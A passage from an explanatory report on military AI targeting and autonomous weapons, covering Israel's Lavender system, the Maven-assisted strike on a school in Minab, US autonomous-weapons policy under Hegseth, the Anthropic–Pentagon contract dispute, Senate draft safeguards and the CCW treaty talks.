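Before the war, proposed human targets were usually senior commanders, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence about each one. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only identity check left was to confirm that the target was a man, which an officer could do by listening to the target's voice. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp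 of approval".

Other software tracked the men and alerted officers when one entered his family home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night. Two sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, though the limit changed over time.

### What the numbers imply

Suppose that the reported figures are right, and that "dozens" of names a day means 50 for one officer.

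| Reported figures | What follows |
|---|---|
| 37,000 names, 10% of them wrong | 3,700 people wrongly marked |
| 37,000 names at 20 seconds each | 206 hours of checking for the entire list |
| 50 names a day for one officer | 17 minutes of checking, with about five wrong names |

One person could have checked the whole list in 26 eight-hour days. The chance that an officer's 50 names contained no mistakes was 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an officer who rejected nobody had almost certainly approved somebody wrongly.

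The check would hardly ever have caught these mistakes, because it could reveal only that a target was a woman. In the typical error the officers described, a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or another man. More time would not have helped unless officers used it to look at other evidence.

The figure of 3,700 could be too low or too high. If staff sampled 300 names, the plausible range from sampling error alone would be about 2,400 to 5,000. A lower threshold would also have added people with weaker evidence against them, which probably raised the error rate above the one in the sample. According to one source, the training data included some civil defence workers, so Lavender may have learned to pick out people like them.

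Lavender would have produced 3,700 wrong names by misjudging only about one civilian in 600. As with the Patriot crews' alarms in 2003, a small error rate does a lot of damage when the software examines a huge number of harmless cases.

We can't calculate a death toll from these figures, because a person on the list was not necessarily attacked and the limit of 20 civilian deaths is not an average. But if a listed man was not a militant, a strike on his home usually had no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his family.

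One officer defended the short checks by saying there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant. That depends on how long a proper check takes. A team of 100 analysts could have finished the list in 23 working days at half an hour per name, but would have needed about a year at a full day per name.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military responded in an April 2024 statement to The Guardian. It called some of the claims "baseless", according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, and said others reflected "a flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law", as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal.

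The version on the IDF's own website makes these points:

- **Hamas's conduct.** Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians and uses civilians as human shields. The IDF attacks only military targets, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and investigates exceptional incidents.
- **Software.** The IDF does not use AI that identifies terrorists or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and does not list confirmed operatives whom the IDF may attack.
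- **Checks.** Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the IDF's additional restrictions.
- **Who is a target.** Members of an organized armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities are lawful targets. This policy did not change during the war.
- **Civilian harm.** Staff assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, using several methods, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. Commanders must judge this from what they know beforehand, not from the results.
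- **Weapons.** The IDF reviews targets before strikes, considers the buildings and civilians nearby when choosing a munition, and tries to reduce civilian harm as far as is feasible. Unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, and aircraft computers calculate where to release them accurately. The clear majority of munitions used are precision-guided.
- **Homes.** The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

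The two sides disagree about what Lavender is, whether officers treated its output as a decision, how much they checked that output and whether they weighed civilian harm case by case. The military's reply gives no figures of its own for how many people were listed, how long officers spent checking each name or how often the system was wrong. Both sides agree that the military uses software to help find targets. In a November 2023 statement preserved in the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

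The denial that the IDF uses predictive AI is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli intelligence commander gave in 2023. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in 2021, and stressed that people make the decisions.

The denial about checks is harder to assess because the reply describes what the directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Both could be accurate. The accounts of six officers with first-hand experience are good evidence that some units barely checked, but they can't show how every unit behaved. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied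 on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many teams could work at once and planners could have prepared targets long before. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

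Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans gave the approval, according to Particle News. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how Maven had performed.

On the first day, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had its own website.

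The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for a strike on a school in Iran. Officers at Central Command had created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Officers are expected to check old data against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

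Later reports disagree about how much to blame the software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people working from old information. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site.

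These accounts are compatible. If people left an outdated entry in a database, software could turn it into a recommendation, and an officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would find that it matched. The officer needed a second source, and a recent satellite photograph would have been enough to raise doubts.

The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence was out of date, and three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts. Automation bias may not explain this detail, which is the most damaging one. If the sources are right, officials ignored the alerts because they were in a hurry, not because they trusted the software too much on this point.

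There were also fewer people to object. The Pentagon had ended its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish them before 3 November. They do not appear to have become public by early December. Until the findings are public, the claims about AI rest on anonymous officials.

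### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn on when people follow a machine's advice, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and identified each as friendly or hostile. Some then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers told some of them that the adviser had been thoroughly tested and others that it was still being tested.

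People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to trust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also mattered.

This suggests a short introduction to a targeting tool could do harm if it makes officers confident without teaching them where the tool fails. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and trained staff might behave differently. The experiment also made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who first hears of a man when Lavender proposes him has not already formed an opinion of him, so the effect could well be stronger in that case.

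### Measuring the operator's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much a person contributes to what a human-machine system does. Their model uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, with a fair coin toss having one bit.

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, for example "attack" or "don't attack", and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before Y is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The person's responsibility is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 1, or 100%, if knowing the recommendation does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

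Suppose a system recommends attacking half of the vehicles it sees, and the operator overrules it with probability d whichever way it leans. H(Z) is then one bit, and:

responsibility = −d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d)

| Operator agrees with the system | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 100% |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

By Douer and Meyer's measure, an operator who has the final say on every attack but agrees with the software 99 times in 100 contributes 8%. They conclude that policies of keeping humans in the loop are misleading, because a person's share is often low even when they perform major functions.

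They mean causal responsibility, not guilt. An officer with a share of 8% may still be fully liable in law.

A low share also doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose two operators use a system that is right 99% of the time. The first approves everything except for a random slip once in 100 cases. The second always follows her own judgment, which is based on separate evidence and is also right 99% of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she disagrees with it in about 2% of cases, which gives her a share of 14%. The first operator's share is not far below that, at 8%, but he catches only 1% of the system's mistakes, while she catches 99%.

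An army can't tell from approval rates whether its officers are using judgment. It could find out by planting known mistakes in training exercises and counting how many the officers reject. By Abraham's account, officers checking Lavender's names would have approved every man it wrongly marked.

### Spending the time that software saves

Defenders argue that these tools can improve human judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts can spend more time analysing it.

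Software that proposes targets can give analysts more time to think about each one, but commanders decide whether it does. By Cukor's figures, an analyst with an hour per target spent 58 minutes collecting information and just under two analysing it. If software cut the collecting to six minutes, the analyst could spend 54 minutes thinking about the same target, or could process nearly eight targets an hour and still think about each for just under two minutes.

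In both Gaza and Iran, commanders seem to have used much of the software's efficiency gain to pursue more targets. One officer interviewed by Abraham recalled the demand "Bring us more targets". In its exercises, the Army used the gain to replace 2,000 people with 20. RUSI judged that Israel's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. This is a criticism more of how these armies used the software than of the software itself.

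The same officer made a better argument for Lavender when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Angry and exhausted people do make terrible decisions. But nobody has published the error rate of officers identifying junior militants by hand, so there is no way to know whether Lavender was better. Even if it was, that would not justify dropping the second check.

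The Cove proposes some checks that fit a short deadline. A second officer would approve the riskier strikes, and a lawyer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. These checks would help only if the officer and the lawyer had a source other than the AI to consult.

Central Command has tightened its procedures since the Minab school strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A program that compared old and new satellite pictures could have flagged the wall around the school. But officials reportedly ignored the alerts they already had, so a new alert would be safer if it blocked the strike until somebody had looked at a recent picture.

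## American policy since the 2023 directive

After the strike on the school in Minab, Central Command added checks on its intelligence. Most of the Pentagon's other orders since 2023 have instead aimed to get autonomous weapons to the troops faster. Congress has responded with reporting requirements and a draft law on human control.

### Replicator

In August 2023, seven months after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced a programme called Replicator. She wanted weapons that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" to keep pace with China. The Pentagon planned to field thousands of expendable autonomous vehicles within about two years, but Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, found the programme's funding uncertain and its details vague.

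By the end of Replicator's two years, the Pentagon had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands. One of the first weapons it chose was the Switchblade 600, a larger version of the loitering munition that American special forces had already used. Early versions could follow a selected target after losing the radio link, but Just Security describes operators flying them until the final dive. That made them semi-autonomous in ordinary use, so Replicator's first purchases did not depend on machines choosing targets.

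Officials promised that people would stay in control. Hicks gave the narrower assurance that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. It was narrower because a commander can be responsible for a drone that nobody is watching. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors, especially if armies used drones in swarms.

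The number of drones alone can have that effect. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, the operator has 30 seconds for each decision. With 100 drones, that falls to six seconds, as little time as a Phalanx crew has. The Pentagon can avoid this by hiring more operators, but then it loses some of the savings that made the drones attractive.

### Orders to move faster

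Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in January 2025, has mostly treated slow approval as the problem. In July 2025 he told the armed services to treat small drones as consumable supplies rather than aircraft, and let colonels and Navy captains buy and test them. This made many more officers responsible for noticing when a drone has an autonomous attack mode and needs senior review. It did not by itself remove any senior review, because most small drones are unarmed or steered by hand.

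Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 went further. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, quotes the strategy's judgment that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth's sentence does not distinguish between software that schedules repairs and a drone that selects targets. The judgment may be true of the repair software, but for the drone, imperfect alignment includes attacking the wrong people.

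In the summer of 2026, Hegseth put uncrewed weapons, and the weapons that defend against them, under a single manager who reports directly to the department's leaders, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*. He then issued two orders on shooting down drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would "not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser to the Pentagon's general counsel.

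There is good reason for urgency, because unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and an officer who refuses permission may leave soldiers exposed. Many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway, since they defend people against equipment or only jam it. But officials must now account for refusing a request, and the reported parts of the memo contain no matching requirement to log a "risk of action", such as a near miss with a friendly aircraft. Patriot crews in 2003 and the cruiser Gettysburg in 2024 shot down friendly aircraft.

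### A smaller test office

The Pentagon's office for operational testing checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth limited it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

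Testing matters more for autonomous weapons because rare errors take many trials to find. If a weapon passes every trial, and the trials resemble its real missions, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below a given level after roughly this many:

trials without an error ≈ 3 ÷ error rate

| Trials, all without an error | Error rate that testers can rule out | Wrong attacks in 10,000 at that rate |
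|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Above 1 in 333 | 30 |
| 100 | Above 1 in 33 | 300 |

A force that buys a few missiles can tolerate more uncertainty than one that plans to launch thousands of drones. Jamming, decoys and bad weather also each need separate trials, because success in clear skies proves little about how a weapon will perform in those conditions.

The cut in funding does not necessarily mean fewer trials, because the armed services run many tests themselves and simulation can replace some flights. A smaller office mainly loses the capacity to check the services' work. The services want the weapons they test, and before 2003 nobody acted on what testers had found about Patriot.

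### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to have "service-like authorities" that would let it buy equipment and shape careers somewhat as the Army or Navy does. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", with engineers and soldiers changing equipment together in quick cycles. He credited Ukraine with teaching the need to adapt. Myers and Tucker (2026) add in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will set up its own component.

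A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who ran the Pentagon's innovation unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their one-page memo of 30 November, obtained by DefenseScoop and described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets these dates:

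| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operating capability |

The memo describes the mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. None of the published lines mentions testing, review or human judgment. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because a one-page list of deadlines need not repeat every policy.

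The quick cycles are a more serious problem for review. Under the 2023 directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms or targets change substantially. If engineers updated a drone every two weeks, and one update in ten changed how it selects targets, it would need 2.6 reviews a year. If the command had 40 such types of drone, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would face 104 reviews a year, or two a week. They could delegate the work, approve a range of updates in advance, or decide that few changes count as substantial. Approval in advance seems best, if every update still has to pass the same set of tests. Deciding that few changes are substantial would be easiest, and outsiders would probably never learn of it.

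### Whether the directive still stands

President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in June. The new version does not appear to have become public by early December, and there is no public record of a waiver.

A secret change is possible, but Congress has made it harder to hide from lawmakers. Basumallik and colleagues trace three requirements through successive defence acts:

- **Fiscal 2024.** The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why.
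- **Fiscal 2025.** It must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed, including any that received a waiver.
- **Fiscal 2026.** It must notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. It may add a classified annex.

The last of these also gives lawmakers some view of the department's legal analysis, according to Lawfare. But the Pentagon does not have to report again if a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the annual report, so an "urgent" exception could continue for years after a single letter to lawmakers.

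These duties keep a few committees informed, but not the public. By July 2026, Just Security had found no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but no official denial either. It mentioned Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, as one that might eventually produce such a weapon.

Officials have not always described the rule correctly. In June, one told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive has never required a human in the loop. The official may have been making a promise about current practice, but such a promise is easier to drop than a written rule.

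Senator Ruben Gallego warned that if the Pentagon hurried its policy revision, an enemy could manipulate a poorly tested weapon into harming allies or civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported his letter, which asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending it, Gallego told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

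Michael Horowitz, who handled the 2023 update, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons whatever the new text contained. Commanders did that with SWORDS in Iraq. They had less reason to worry about Patriot in 2003, because its faults were not obvious until it shot down friendly aircraft.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In his order of 9 January 2026, Hegseth required vendors to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, which the Pentagon rejected on 27 February.

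Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He did not oppose such weapons permanently, and he supported the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use the models that way, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out.

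President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against an American technology firm "unprecedented". The war with Iran began the day after the Pentagon's decision, and the military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help plan its first attacks. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

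Other developers accepted broader terms. xAI agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks, and Google reportedly accepted a similar standard in April. OpenAI also accepted all lawful purposes, but its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the terms. It also said it would supply the models only through the cloud.

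The condition about human control is weaker than it sounds, because the 2023 directive lets autonomous weapons proceed once officials approve them. The cloud requirement may be the stricter limit in practice, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a data centre.

Neither company's terms could have kept the United States from building autonomous drones, because the software that steers a drone into a truck is usually a small image-recognition program, not a large language model. Limits on language models matter more for targeting systems such as Maven, where a model might one day plan an attack and pass the orders to weapons. Just Security notes that Scale AI, a defence contractor, already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps, and that the directive leaves unclear how to classify this.

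The Pentagon's best argument is that a president should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders also need to know that a system will still work tomorrow. But Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. A customer that knows in advance what a product may not be used for can plan around the limits or buy another product, and a ban on sudden shutdowns would address most of the worry about reliability. The developer may also know better than the buyer where its model fails.

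The administration has since written its position into wider policy. Trump's June memorandum requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, with exceptions lasting at most a year. Human Rights Watch took the rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That conclusion is a little too strong, since a military can reject a supplier's rules and keep strict ones of its own. But the rejection does make the Pentagon's internal rules, and the 90-day rewrite, more important.

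### What the Senate draft would require

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026. The draft's rules on autonomous weapons come largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

It would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" from policy into law, along with the senior review. It would also add something the directive lacks, a list of what human judgment requires in practice. Some of the items answer problems in earlier cases:

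| Requirement in the draft, as Liang summarizes it | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| A way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control | Nobody could call off the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia |
| Adequate monitoring data for the people in control | The large screens on the Vincennes did not show altitude |
| Records of the data and logic used to select targets | The Vincennes did not save what its captain had called up on his display |
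| A database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Patriot crews did not learn of errors that testers had already seen |

(The law would not bind Russia, but the Zaporizhzhia attack illustrates the problem.)

The first requirement could be very strict or quite loose, depending on whether it covers only a weapon's design. If it does, a drone with an abort button complies because it has a method of termination, even if jamming blocks the signal. If the law instead requires that someone be able to intervene throughout the mission, the drone must stop attacking when its link fails, and a Harpy without a data link would be illegal for American forces. The drafters could settle this with one sentence specifying what a weapon must do when it loses contact.

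Expendable drones would make record-keeping harder. A saved copy of the software and the mission file would show what a drone was able to attack, but not what it saw. The drone would have to transmit images before impact to preserve that information, and jamming might prevent this.

The draft would ban the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft does not cover AI that selects nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. A president could therefore decide personally to launch and still rely on a target list that software produced, much as officers did with conventional targets in Iran.

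The draft still does not explain what level of human judgment is enough to plan an attack, according to NOTUS. Basumallik and colleagues add that it does not address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip senior review in an emergency. The draft also relies on the operational test office to check that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon proposes to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

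The House version would require less. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Pentagon would decide the details.

### The bill's progress

Disputes over other subjects have held up the bill. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later, the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212. According to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), the House also arranged to attach the bill to a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate.

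The Senate does not appear to have voted on the policy bill again by early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a mid-November summary of a draft spending bill, still cites the policy bill by its Senate number, S. 4784. Congress usually passes the defence act in December, after negotiators from the two chambers merge their texts, so the rules could still become law, be weakened or be dropped.

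### Law against speed

These years can be read as a gradual move to write human control into American law. Congress has added a reporting duty in each of the last three defence acts, and the Senate committee has now drafted substantive rules with Republican support. Members of both parties are concerned about oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months, although he concluded that the rules must also take account of what adversaries are building. Horowitz thought a law making people central to decisions about force was a good example of what Congress could contribute.

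The other interpretation is that the push for speed is weakening human control without any formal repeal. The directive's wording on human judgment can stay the same while fewer people test the weapons, officials have to justify delaying them, and software changes faster than anyone can review it. The Pentagon had also ended its programme for reducing civilian harm before the strike on Minab.

So far the second reading fits the evidence better. The orders to move faster are in force, while the laws already passed mostly require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done. These reports are useful, but they prevent a bad weapon only if lawmakers object in time. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has fielded an autonomous weapon without the required review, and a smaller test office might concentrate on the riskiest weapons.

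The Senate draft of the bill contains the new safeguards and permission for an autonomous warfare command, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If the bill fails, the safeguards will have no force. The command needs legislation to become a full combatant command, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act, so much of its work could begin anyway.

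Even the safeguards already in law are on a slower schedule. The fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, three months after the new command is due to start operating. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Maven easily qualifies, but the software for a new attack drone used by one small unit might not.

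## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2014–2026

The rules in the Senate draft would bind only American forces. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss rules that could bind other armies too. In November 2026 they gave themselves until 2028 to write a text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

### A convention with 128 vetoes

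The CCW dates from 1980 and bans no weapons by itself. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which cover landmines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects. The newest is from 2003. A state has to obey only the protocols it joins. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a popular precedent because it banned a weapon before armies had used it in war. The convention has 128 parties, and 111 states had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

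The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, it would pass 28% of the time. At 95% each, it would pass about once in 700 attempts. The real odds are better, because governments influence one another and most dislike being the only one to object. But a powerful state that is willing to object alone can block any decision, including the adoption of an agenda.

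A state that dislikes a protocol may want to block it rather than just decline to join, because a treaty that most countries have joined puts pressure on the rest.

The main argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the big military powers in the talks. India made this point at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* from the United Nations. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned at the same meeting against moving the talks elsewhere.

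### From discussion to a draft

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend.

The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and accountability can't pass to a machine. States should operate the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". Other principles cover legal reviews, hacking, theft by terrorists and the protection of civilian research. The principles are not binding, and they set no minimum for what a person must know or decide about an attack. Because human-machine interaction "may take various forms",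 both a commander who draws a box on a map and a pilot who steers a drone into a tank could satisfy them.

The expert group's later mandates moved slowly towards a treaty. The 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years and kept revising a single draft, the "rolling text".

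Support for basing a treaty on this draft grew during the March 2026 session. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, counted over 40 states ready to negotiate on it at the start of the session and over 70 at the end.

### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. (The full Assembly votes again later, with slightly different numbers.)

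| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals barely changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The latest called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two.

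The 163 states that voted in favour may not all want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of guidelines. Three weeks after the vote, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

### What governments want

**The United States** wants a non-binding text. In a paper of 4 November 2026, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it argued that states could revise such a text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that Washington formally asked at least six countries to back it.

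Russia also says that existing law is enough. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with that law, but wants each state to choose its own form of control. A state could then call almost any arrangement "control", including the launch of a drone that nobody can stop. Israel, which makes Harpy, has also argued that existing law is enough. India and Turkey support the American preference for guidelines, according to Le Poidevin.

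**China** sounds more favourable to a ban, but its definition leaves very little to prohibit. In papers from 2018 and 2022 it listed five features of the weapons it finds unacceptable:

1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes at any point in the mission.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of the conditions and the target.
5. They learn by themselves, in ways that go beyond what people expected.

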